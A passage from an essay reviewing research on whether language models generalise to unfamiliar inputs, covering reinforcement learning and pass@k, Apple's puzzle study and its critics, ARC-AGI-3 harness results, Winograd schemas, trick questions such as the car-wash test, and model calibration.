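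The Algorithmic Bridge takes this as strong evidence that AI models generalise only to what is already familiar. Vafa and colleagues report that the orbit model predicted orbits nearly perfectly in solar systems it hadn't seen, though The Algorithmic Bridge writes that the predictions failed there. The model failed when it had to apply what it had learned to a new question. The LLMs may know Newton's law and not apply it to a table of numbers, so their results don't show that they don't know it. All three models date from 2025, so the results may not hold for models from late 2026.

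### What typos change inside a model

Even a model with a general procedure may fail if it represents the prompt incorrectly. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) studied how unusual spelling affects a model's internal representations. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network trained to describe another model's internal numbers in terms of a few active features. Some features correspond to concepts people can recognise.

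For each token, the autoencoder takes a list x of the model's internal numbers and calculates

z = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Dz

Here W, b and D hold learned settings, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each positive number in z is an active feature, and x̂ is the autoencoder's attempt to reconstruct x. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λΣzᵢ

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions, and the second keeps most features inactive. The constant λ sets the balance between them. An input probably differs from the autoencoder's training data if the autoencoder needs many more features than usual to represent it, or reconstructs it poorly.

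The researchers first trained a small transformer, with 25 million weights, on simple stories that they expected to contain no typos. Its tokens were single letters, so a typo couldn't change how the text split into tokens. When they put a typo in every word, the number of active features in one of its layers rose by nearly 30%. They interpret the extra features as representing concepts that aren't in the text.

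They then put typos into the questions of MMLU, a large multiple-choice test covering many subjects:

| Model | No typos | Typos in 5% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7% | 51.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.1% | 74.9% |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano | 91.3% | 86.5% |

The number of active features in Llama also rose with the number of typos. This fits the idea that extra concepts distract the model, but typos could separately cause both the extra features and the wrong answers. The autoencoder for the small transformer was also trained on clean text, so some of the extra features may reflect the autoencoder's own difficulty with typos. Whatever the extra features mean, accuracy dropped. Common typos are hardly outside an LLM's training distribution, so even a fairly mild distribution shift can reduce a model's accuracy.

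### Do results from small models apply to large ones?

The best evidence that they can is the similarity between Li and Webb's models and Llama. A transformer with about 90 million weights, trained on meaningless tokens, developed heads for abstract roles much like those in a language model with 70 billion weights. But it didn't develop the other two kinds of head that Yang and colleagues found. Instead, its internal numbers changed from layer to layer in a different way to produce the right token. Li and Webb suspect that training on more kinds of rule would produce the missing heads, but haven't tested this.

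A larger model isn't always quicker to learn a rule. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, Li and Webb compared their usual network with one of only half a million weights. When the small network first mastered the task, its flip rate was already 96%. The larger one mastered the task much sooner, but it used a shortcut, and its flip rate was 0% at that point. It developed the general mechanism only after about 6.5 times as much training. Li and Webb think the small network had too little capacity for the shortcut. An LLM has far more capacity, so it may be able to store many shortcuts, but its training data are also far more diverse.

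The experiments with lines and waves are harder to apply to language. Yadlowsky and colleagues point out that it isn't clear what would count in ordinary text as a separate kind of function or a mixture of two kinds. They also tried to train a version of their model on tokens, as in an LLM, but could barely reduce its loss.

Learning a general rule for one task also doesn't mean a model has learned one for another. Words of every kind repeat in text, so an LLM's training data contains many varied examples of repetition. It contains far fewer examples of a cipher that shifts each letter two places along the alphabet, which GPT-4 almost never decoded correctly. Researchers therefore have to look for general mechanisms one task at a time. They could do this with Llama because its weights are public, but outsiders can't alter the internal numbers of most leading commercial models.

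## Have reasoning models overcome the limit?

In tests by McCoy and colleagues, GPT-4 almost never managed to form a word from the second letter of each word in a list, and o1 almost always did. o1 had been trained to predict text and had also practised solving problems through reinforcement learning. Researchers disagree about whether this practice gives a model new abilities or helps it make better use of those it already had.

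### How a model learns from its own attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe the usual method, which needs problems whose answers a program can check:

1. The model writes several attempts at a problem, each with a chain of thought and a final answer.
2. A program compares each answer with the correct one, or runs the model's code on a set of tests. The reward is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.
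3. Gradient descent adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more probable and failed ones less probable.

The loss is a variant of −R log p. Many versions first subtract the average reward for the problem from each attempt's reward. If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as 0.75 and each failure as −0.25. Training raises the probability of every token in a successful attempt, even the useless ones, because the program checks only the result. Over thousands of problems, though, steps that often lead to correct answers, such as testing a result or abandoning a bad approach, become more common.

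If all eight attempts fail, each one counts as 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has less than a 1% chance of solving it in eight. This kind of training therefore works best on problems the model can already solve occasionally.

### What happens at run time

A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so a long calculation may not fit into a single step. A chain of thought spreads the calculation over many steps. Whatever the model writes becomes part of its input, so it can write down a carried digit and use it in the next column. It can also note that an approach has failed and try another.

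Repeated attempts also help if a reliable checker can recognise a correct answer. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% chance of solving it at least once in 20 attempts. With the checker, the system therefore solves the problem 64% of the time, compared with 5% if it picks an attempt at random.

Tools can help a model with inputs that it can't handle using its weights alone. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, argue that for some inputs, no practical change to the weights would be enough. A question about yesterday's news requires information that wasn't in the training data, which a search engine can find. Multiplying two twenty-digit numbers requires more precision than they think a network can learn, but the model can use a calculator.

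They admit that their formal result is true by definition, since adding a resource can't shrink the set of problems a system can solve. The practical difficulty is determining when to use it, because a model may give a fluent wrong answer without ever using an available tool, such as a calculator. Their ideal system identifies how an input is unfamiliar, chooses a response, and checks the result before answering.

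Reasoning models may succeed because the system makes and checks many attempts, even though the underlying model is as limited as before. Alternatively, training the model on its own solutions to a huge number of problems may have widened its training distribution, so that fewer problems are unfamiliar to it. If the first explanation is right, a model without this training should be able to find the same answers given enough attempts.

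### Does reinforcement learning add anything new?

Yue and colleagues tested this prediction with *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, the chance of solving it within k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the easier one 30% of the time and the harder one 2% of the time. After reinforcement learning, it solves the easier one 90% of the time but never solves the harder one.

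| Attempts (k) | Base model, easier problem | Base model, harder problem | Base model, pass@k | Trained model, pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 2% | 16% | 45% |
| 10 | 97% | 18% | 58% | 50% |
| 128 | 100% | 92% | 96% | 50% |

The trained model is much better with one attempt, but the base model can solve more of the test if it gets enough attempts.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than the same model after reinforcement learning when both had 128 attempts. In another experiment, a model's average accuracy on its training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% during reinforcement learning, while the share it could solve in 256 attempts fell.

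A base model could do well on this measure by guessing final answers. The researchers therefore read the chains of thought behind correct answers to the hardest solvable problems in GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems. Of the 25 that the base model had solved, 24 had at least one valid chain of thought. The researchers also calculated the probabilities that the base model assigned to the trained model's solutions to two competition problems, and these were about as high as for its own more typical answers. They concluded that the trained models' reasoning was already present in the base models.

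This conclusion supports critics who think reinforcement learning adds little. But it also means that next-token training had already produced models that could write valid solutions to difficult problems, which is more than many critics expected. And an answer that appears once in 100 attempts is of little use to someone who can't tell which attempt is correct. A model that gives the answer most of the time after reinforcement learning has a different range of behaviour in practice, even if the base model could have produced the same text.

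Their experiments covered models of up to 32 billion weights, and they left open whether much more training would change the result. They also found that *distillation*, in which a model learns from a stronger model's chains of thought, did let the model solve problems that its base version couldn't.

Other researchers have reported that reinforcement learning itself can produce new abilities. In *ProRL* (2025), researchers at Nvidia trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on varied problems, including logic puzzles. The trained model solved some kinds of problem that the starting model had failed on every attempt. Lifan Yuan and colleagues (2025) first taught a model individual operations on strings of letters, then used reinforcement learning to train it on pairs of operations. It could then handle longer sequences of operations than any in that training. The small models trained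 on letter puzzles had failed at a new pairing of two familiar operations, so the kind of training seems to matter here.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) contradicts Yue and colleagues in its title, which claims that this training can take a model beyond its base. A curriculum orders the training problems, usually from easy to hard. This could make it less likely that all eight attempts at a hard problem fail. If success on easy problems raises a model's chance on a harder one from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, eight attempts will include a success more than half the time, and the model can start learning from the harder problem.

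These results are compatible. Short training on standard mathematics problems may mostly make existing skills more reliable, while longer or better-ordered training can combine those skills into new ones. Even then, a base model with an astronomical number of attempts would eventually produce any given solution by chance, so comparisons are useful only at numbers of attempts that are practical to run.

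### Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) at Apple compared models with and without this kind of reasoning on four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules.

The best known is the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of discs sits on one of three pegs, and the player has to move it to another peg, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. To move three discs, we move the top two to the spare peg in three moves, move the largest disc, and put the other two on top of it in three more. Each extra disc doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one, so n discs take at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

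In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers have to swap sides by sliding and jumping along a row. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. Blocks World involves rearranging stacks of blocks.

On the smallest puzzles, models without a long chain of thought did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium puzzles, reasoning models did better even when both could use the same total number of tokens, which suggests that extra attempts can't always replace reasoning training. On large puzzles, the accuracy of both kinds of model fell to almost zero.

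| Puzzle | Size at which reasoning models began to collapse | Moves needed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 7 or 8 discs | 127 or 255 |
| Checker Jumping | 4 checkers of each colour | 24 |
| River Crossing | 3 actors and 3 agents | 11 |

Near these sizes, the models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they were mostly far below their token limit. Giving them the solution method in the prompt didn't help. Marcus quotes Iman Mirzadeh, who argued that this showed the models' process was "not logical and intelligent".

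#### The objections

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) objected that the experiment confused reasoning with the ability to write out a very long answer. Some outputs included a note that moves were being left out to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked instead for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 discs, which takes 32,767 moves, several models wrote one in under 5,000 tokens. But Lawsen ran only a few trials, and programs for this puzzle are common online.

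Lawsen also pointed out that small errors accumulate, as they do over the digits of a long sum. A model that gets each token right 99.99% of the time gets all 10,000 tokens of an answer right only 37% of the time.

A constant error rate per move doesn't fit the results, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved a little under 80% of the puzzles with seven discs. Eight discs take about twice as many moves, so at the same error rate it should have solved about 0.8², or a little over 60%, but it solved almost none. Either its error rate rose on the longer puzzle or it no longer wrote out the whole answer.

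Shojaee and colleagues replied that the models hadn't run out of room for their output. With eight discs, the first wrong move typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves. They also removed the randomness from one model's choice of tokens, and its accuracy still collapsed. This rules out unlucky sampling, but a model can also make slips without randomness. If the models had already learned the method but made slips in carrying it out, that would also explain why giving them the method again didn't help.

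The best objection was that the original River Crossing tests included impossible puzzles, with six or more pairs of people and a boat that holds three. The revised paper uses only puzzles with fewer than six pairs, and the researchers stand by their finding because the models were already failing with three pairs.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, using only solvable versions of River Crossing. The model reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs when the boat held four people, so a long solution was not enough to make it fail. This version is easy because one pair can stay in the boat and take the others across one pair at a time, which takes 197 crossings. The model had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

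They also asked for the Tower of Hanoi solution a few moves at a time, so that no single answer was very long. The model still began to fail at around eight discs, so the output limit explains at most part of the failure.

In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus accepts that people also make mistakes on long puzzles, but replies that we build calculators to avoid such mistakes. He also dismisses the hope that a bigger model will succeed, arguing that nobody can know in advance how big a model a given task needs. In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, he reports that Lawsen's comment began as a joke and contains mathematical errors. The comment's point about unsolvable puzzles is still correct.

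These puzzles are a poor test of unfamiliar inputs. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so a model that fails on the eight-disc version does so despite plenty of relevant training text. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that large River Crossing puzzles are rarer online, but they couldn't count them in the training data. Their results are better evidence that the models of early 2025 couldn't reliably carry out a long procedure. Subbarao Kambhampati thinks reasoning models learn to approximate the steps of an algorithm over longer and longer stretches. On that view, they can keep improving without ever being as reliable as a conventional program.

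### Games without instructions

In 2019, François Chollet, whose textbook takes a position close to the strong version of the critics' argument, introduced a different sort of test, ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), scores stayed below 20% until 2024. As scores rose, Chollet and his colleagues made a harder version, ARC-AGI-2, and then changed the format entirely.

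*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes the third version of the benchmark as a collection of small games without instructions. The player must work out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so trying everything at random earns little. The games don't use language or outside knowledge, and people can solve all of them.

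In March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.50%. Later scores on the same standard harness rose quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also gives Astra's results on a second harness:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's context management |
|---|---|---|
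| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

On the standard harness, the model has to select which notes to carry forward through a game. The other harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, so the model can continue from its earlier reasoning instead of starting again from its notes.

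#### What the gap between the harnesses means

Astra's weights were the same in both tests, so its lower score on the standard harness doesn't mean that it lacked the ability to work out the games. Much of the difference came from Astra losing track of its earlier reasoning there. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored higher on the other harness with reasoning effort set to none than on the standard one with maximum effort.

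But the harness didn't supply the rules of the games. TNW describes its settings as documented features that any developer can use. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes using similar settings with GPT-5.6 Sol. Tripling Sol's 7.8% on the standard harness would give only about 23%, far below Astra's score, so the model matters too. Other developers have reported near-perfect scores for Claude Opus 5 with their own harnesses. Strands Agents, which makes one of these harnesses, self-reports a score of 99.95%.

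On the same harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%, a large improvement that doesn't depend on OpenAI's context management. Many people compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but those scores come from different harnesses.

Astra also needed little experience to learn the games. On the second harness, it used fewer actions than the typical person on 96% of levels, and on average about half as many. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure even after AI systems learned to finish the games. But running the tests on this harness cost $17,000 to $24,000, while the people in ARC Prize's study earned about $13 per game they attempted.

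Developers had seen a preview of the format in July 2025, and some may have trained their models on similar games, which would have widened the training distribution. But the games in the test weren't public, so a model couldn't have memorised their solutions and had to work out how each game behaved.

The games are still a narrow kind of unfamiliar situation. They have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same action in the same position always has the same effect. ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim that Astra can learn any skill a person can.

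### Mathematics with and without known answers

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very difficult problems whose writers know the answers, and a program can check the model's answers. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score was about 5% when the test launched in July 2025. Epoch AI, which runs the test, later corrected many faulty problems and left 43 in the set. In September 2026, Astra solved 42 of the 43, or 97.6%. OpenAI rounds this to 98% in its announcement.

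Some of the test's problems were corrected between the two results, so part of the rise from 5% to 97.6% may not reflect better models. But the corrections alone couldn't explain so large a rise. Epoch now considers the test too easy to distinguish between the best models.

Open problems are harder to use as a test, because nobody knows in advance how difficult they are. In one test on 68 open problems from Erdős's collection, AI solved only two within the fixed budget. The earlier study with Gemini found seemingly new solutions to only five of 700 listed conjectures. A model can therefore answer nearly every question correctly on a very hard exam and still fail on most open problems. Mathematicians choose exam problems they have solved themselves, while an open problem may need ideas nobody has had yet.

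In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many include proofs that Lean can check. A reader still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended, but that is much easier than checking a long proof by hand. OpenAI warned that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, according to TNW.

We can't infer how often the model succeeds from the number of manuscripts, because the failures are left out. But a single correct, new proof is enough to count against the strong version of the critics' argument.

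### Does this refute the critics?

These results refute the claim that language models can't solve new problems. Astra learned to play games it had never seen, and the Lean proofs don't depend on anyone's opinion of how similar a problem was to the training data. Chollet and Watson claim that models fail on novel problems, however simple. The results contradict that claim unless "novel" excludes anything a model can build from familiar parts.

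A critic could adopt that definition. The parts of Astra's games, such as mazes, guards and moving objects, may all be familiar, like the steps of the Riemann proof. The critic would then be claiming that models fail when even the parts are new. But people also solve new problems mostly by combining things they know, and this narrower claim no longer predicts failure in most of the unusual situations that originally worried the critics.

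The moderate version is more defensible. Harder or less familiar problems can still lower a model's chance of success, and an engineer can't tell from an ARC-AGI-3 score where else the model will fail. Astra's improvement on unfamiliar games didn't carry over to everything. TNW reports that it did no better than its predecessor on one broad index of tests by the firm Artificial Analysis, and got worse at some tasks, including customer support for banks.

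#### The hybrid reply

Another reply is that models can solve the puzzles by writing code. In *Seven replies*, Marcus calls this "a huge win for neurosymbolic AI", since code is symbolic. He compares it to a student using software to do an integral in a mathematics exam, when the teacher wanted to know whether the student understood the method. Shojaee and colleagues make the same comparison, and add that code for their puzzles was probably in the training data.

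That is a good objection to Lawsen's test with 15 discs, but it is weaker for unfamiliar games. When researchers gave Astra a place to run code, it wrote separate tools for each ARC-AGI-3 game. In one maze game, it began with a program for finding paths, then added others for combat and for predicting the movements of patrols, and checked the programs' predictions against what happened. It couldn't have downloaded ready-made programs for these games, because it first had to work out their rules. Shojaee and colleagues themselves consider tool use valuable evidence when the model has to develop a solution that isn't already known.

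Astra also scored its 62.7% in a harness that could not run code, so the symbolic notes that Marcus took as vindication came from the network, not from software that programmers had added.

The hybrid reply is more convincing as a claim about complete systems. A model with a calculator, a search engine and a Lean checker can do things its weights alone can't, as Wang and colleagues also argue. The need for these tools counts against the claim that next-token training is enough for reliable reasoning. But if the complete system solves unfamiliar problems, that refutes the claim that systems built around language models can't, whichever part produced the solution.

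#### When nobody can check the answer

Most of the successes are in tasks where a program can check the answer, such as a number, a proof or the state of a game. The check supplies the reward in training and can signal when to stop searching. No comparable check exists for whether a legal strategy is wise or a historical explanation is correct. People can grade such answers, but they are slower and may reward an argument because it sounds convincing.

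Skills learned on checkable problems may still carry over to these fields. Looking for mistakes and considering alternatives are useful almost everywhere, and a model that has learned to do this in mathematics may also do it when giving legal advice. But high scores in mathematics don't measure how often that happens. In *AI #197*, Mowshowitz found OpenAI's later GPT-6.2 Astra more intelligent than its predecessors but less useful in many ways. This is one user's impression, but a test with definite answers could miss such a difference.

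Some tasks have checkable results but allow no practice attempts. A model can test a program twenty times before submitting it, and a wasted move in ARC-AGI-3 only lowers the score. The reactor controller that Cummings worries about, however, might have to respond correctly to an unfamiliar fault the first time. Engineers could let it practice in a simulator, but the simulator would have to reproduce a fault that nobody had anticipated.

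## Do language models show common sense in unfamiliar situations, and do people do better?

People often have to act when they can't practise first and no program can check their answer. A driver who has never seen an overturned trailer can still tell that it blocks the lane. Common sense here means applying everyday knowledge of objects, people and causes to a situation that is new to the person or system.

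The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who helped run the analogy tests with shuffled alphabets, judges understanding by whether a system does the right thing in a new situation. One of her examples of a system that lacks understanding is a Tesla that stopped in 2021 for a stop sign on a billboard. The science writer Grace Huckins explains that the sign was part of a photograph of a police officer. The car recognised the red octagon, but a human driver would also have known that signs on billboards don't control traffic.

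Cummings sets a different standard in IEEE Spectrum, where she writes that LLMs can't cope with a lack of information or assess whether their own estimates are good enough. A system that does the right thing 95% of the time could meet Mitchell's standard but fail this one if it is just as confident the other 5% of the time. Another system might often fail but still meet Cummings's standard by reliably asking for help first.

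### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test that seemed to require common sense. Each item is a pair of nearly identical sentences, called a Winograd schema:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

"It" refers to the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. Grammar doesn't show this, because the two sentences have the same structure. A person can tell from knowing that when an object doesn't fit into a container, either the object is too large or the container is too small.

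The test uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. A program that always picks the most recent noun, or follows any other rule that ignores the changed word, will therefore get half the answers right on average. People should get nearly all of them right.

But pairing the sentences doesn't block every shortcut. Mitchell's Quanta Magazine essay *What Does It Mean for AI to Understand?* (2021) gives the example "The sports car passed the mail truck because it was going faster", paired with a version that says "slower". A model that associates sports cars with speed and mail trucks with slowness gets both versions right without working out what it means for one vehicle to pass another. Levesque's rules excluded sentences like this, but it was hard to tell which sentences broke the rules, because that depends on which words appear together in a particular collection of text.

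The test stayed hard for computers for several years. At a competition in 2016, the best of six systems got 58% right. Researchers then began using language models trained on large amounts of text, often fine-tuned on similar pronoun questions. By November 2019, one of these models had scored 90.1% on a standard set of 273 sentences.

The same researchers also created WinoGrande, a set of 44,000 sentences written by paid online workers, and used a fairly simple AI method to remove the sentences that were too easy. Within about two years the best models scored close to 90% on this set too, compared with about 94% for people. But the filter had separated some sentences from their twins, so a habit of favoring one answer could again raise a model's score. A later study counted an answer as correct only if the model got both twins right, and the models did much worse than people. This test is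 stricter because a model that always picks the sports car gets half the sentences right but none of the pairs.

#### Why the designers weren't convinced

In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Kocijan, Davis and colleagues accept that machines have largely beaten the test but deny that they therefore have common sense. Two of the group, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, had developed the challenge with Levesque, and Marcus is also a co-author. They say they were wrong to assume that a computer must use common sense for a task because people do. A model trained on pronoun questions might use the relative sizes of objects and containers to work out what "it" refers to, but fail to use the same facts when planning how to load a van.

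The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had predicted this outcome in a 2011 email to Davis, warning that the challenge would lead to clever techniques for one narrow kind of sentence without solving the problem of understanding.

Defenders of language models could reasonably complain that critics trusted the test until machines passed it. Kocijan and colleagues at least blame the design of their own test. Their point about practice on pronoun questions applies less to GPT-3, which got nearly 90% right without special training on them. Their argument that passing a narrow test is weak evidence of common sense also implies that failing one is weak evidence of its absence.

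One suggestion is to test models on broader tasks, such as reading a long document and answering open questions about it. Marcus has proposed asking an AI system to watch a new film and explain why a character did something or why a line is funny. He told Hoffmann that models might get this partly right some of the time, but nowhere near as reliably as the average person. Such tests come closer to measuring everyday understanding, but people may disagree about the right answers.

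### Should you walk to the car wash?

Many recent tests instead hide a simple fact behind a distracting detail. In early 2026 a question spread online about whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there.

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Felix Wunderlich asked each model the question ten times. Five models chose driving every time, and 33 never did. He reports that 71.5% of 10,000 people chose driving. Wunderlich's company benefits from such failures because it sells tools meant to make models more reliable, but the test is easy to repeat.

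Most of the wrong answers recommended walking to save fuel. Two models from the search company Perplexity correctly recommended driving, but their reasoning was just as bad. They said that walking burns calories, and that producing the food to replace them causes pollution.

*The Model Says Walk* (2026) shows how the distance misleads models. The researchers varied the distance in the car wash question and in a similar question about a coffee shop. A preference for walking to the coffee shop should weaken as the distance grows, but the distance to the car wash shouldn't matter, because the car has to be there. In all seven models tested, the preference for walking changed with distance in much the same way for both questions. The need to bring the car only lowered that preference by a roughly constant amount.

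The models seemed to treat the need for the car as one consideration among several, when it should have settled the question. For example, if a short distance gives walking 6 points and the need for the car takes away 4, walking still has the higher score.

The rest of the prompt can also change the result. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 trials when the prompt contained only a short procedure for structured reasoning. When the researchers put the same procedure inside two longer prompts of the kind used in products, the model answered correctly in 0 of 20 trials with one and 6 of 20 with the other. So the model had the necessary knowledge, but the surrounding text affected whether it used it.

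#### A thousand similar traps

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) introduces 1,145 questions that each contain an impossible plan, such as carrying water with a slotted spoon or using a lighter 50 metres underwater. The questions include numbers that prompt a calculation, and a model passes only if it points out the problem and doesn't go along with the plan.

Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the twelve models, with 54.8%. GPT-5.5 scored 45.5%, and eight models scored below 30%. When the researchers asked some of the models about the same facts without the misleading task, the models often answered correctly. *BrainBench* (2026) similarly attributes an average score of 40% on questions with an unstated physical constraint to models not applying knowledge they had.

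The test gives some evidence of what kinds of mistakes models make, but its low scores don't measure how often they make them in everyday use, because the researchers kept questions that a strong model had failed and rewrote ones that were too easy for it. If a model fails 10% of a set of questions and we keep only those, it scores zero on the remaining test.

#### Riddles without a trick

A famous riddle asks how a cowboy can ride into town on Friday, stay three days and ride out on Friday. The answer is that his horse is named Friday. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed the second "Friday" to "Monday", so the literal answer is correct. They altered 30 riddles this way and gave both versions to nine models and 100 people.

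| | Original riddles | Altered riddles | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% | 67.9% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | 65.8% |

The averages in the last column are nearly the same, but people and models had trouble with opposite versions of the riddles. About 91% of the models' mistakes on altered riddles came from answering as if there were a trick when there wasn't. ChatGPT's old answer about ten kilograms of steel and one kilogram of feathers was a similar mistake.

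Memorization seems to be part of the cause. The researchers gave each model the first 40% of an original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. When a model reproduced a riddle closely, it was more likely to solve the original and less likely to solve the altered version. However, all the models ran without an extended chain of thought, so the results may not apply to the same models when they reason at length.

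### Which failures have gone away?

Some published failures no longer occur in the newest models. In Wunderlich's test, every earlier Claude model failed the car wash question all ten times, while Claude Opus 4.6 got it right all ten times. Two Gemini 3 models also had perfect scores. But newer models weren't always better. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, and its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were never right.

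Passing one trick question also does not reliably predict whether a model will pass similar ones. Claude Opus 4.6 had one of the largest drops on the altered riddles and avoided only 44.5% of the traps set by Wu, Xue and colleagues. Once a question becomes famous, it is also more likely to appear in a model's training data.

SimpleBench gives a better picture of progress because it has over 200 questions about space, time, social situations and verbal tricks. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.7%. Gemini 3 Pro had reached 76.4% by November 2025, and Claude Fable 81.9% by June 2026. The human score is 83.7%.

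The remaining gap of 1.8 points equals about four questions. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, the human figure comes from nine people who answered some of the questions. If individual scores typically vary by 10 points, the average of nine people has a standard error of about 3 points, so this test can't show whether people are still ahead of the best model. But it does show that the large gap of 2024 has mostly closed on questions written to be easy for people and hard for models.

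### Do models know when they are likely to be wrong?

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, about 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 70% should be correct. Next-token training encourages calibration on familiar text, as in the tea example.

Real models can be well calibrated too. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 compares the model's confidence with its accuracy on a large multiple-choice exam. The two matched closely after next-token training, but less well after the further training that turned GPT-4 into a chatbot. Cummings's claim that LLMs cannot assess their estimates is therefore too strong for ordinary exam questions.

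Low loss on familiar text doesn't guarantee calibration on unfamiliar inputs, for the same reason that it doesn't guarantee correct answers. For example, in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) trained a small transformer on a million solutions to the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. The network failed on only two of 3,000 new, randomly scrambled boards.

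He then gave it a board one move from the solution. The network played a few wrong moves and lost by trying to move a tile that couldn't move. It had given its first mistakes probabilities of over 97%.

The network must have had practice at the last move, since it had to make that move correctly to finish every other puzzle. But it had almost certainly never seen a puzzle start from a nearly solved board, because only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of the solution. The probabilities did not indicate that this starting point was unfamiliar.

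Language models can be just as confident in a mistake as this network, which had learned nothing except sliding tiles. *The Model Says Walk* measures preferences in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities. On the car wash question, the six models that preferred walking had average scores from 2.2, which means walking is about nine times as probable as driving, to 13.8, which means it is about a million times as probable.

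Users who can't see a model's probabilities can ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. In Wunderlich's test, this would have raised doubts about the 15 models that gave mixed answers, but not about the 33 that gave the wrong answer all ten times.

A model can also identify a problem and still fail to act on it. In the tests by Wu, Xue and colleagues, the Chinese model GLM-5.1 identified the impossible condition but still went along with the plan on 44% of the questions, and it avoided the trap on only 27%. This is close to what Cummings means by a lack of judgment, since the model had the information it needed to stop. Her concern therefore has good support on unfamiliar questions, although none of these results shows that better training couldn't fix the problem.

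### Sutskever's two students

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said models generalise "dramatically worse than people" in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He was puzzled that models can do so well on hard tests but still introduce a second bug when asked to fix one, and then bring back the first.

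Sutskever imagines two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and learns every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, because that student's success depends less on preparation for the contest. Sutskever thinks models resemble the first student but are prepared even more thoroughly, since their developers can collect every past competition problem and generate more. He suspects that companies often choose training tasks with published tests in mind, which would make the scores overstate the models' general ability.

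The comparison doesn't fit language models perfectly, because the first student studied only one subject and an LLM has read about nearly everything. Patel suggested that this reading might be like 10,000 hours of practice in every field at once, with little generalisation between them. Sutskever replied that it is very hard to tell how a model relies on its training data.

His claim was an expert's judgment, and he gave no measurements for it. His company also hopes to succeed with a different approach, so he has an interest in the current one being weak. "Generalise worse" could mean that models are less accurate on unfamiliar tasks, that they need more data to learn a skill, or that their abilities are less even, and the evidence differs for each.

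### Accuracy on unfamiliar tasks

People's reasoning also gets worse when the content is unfamiliar. In a task by the psychologist Peter Wason, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to say which cards you must turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel has an even number on its back.

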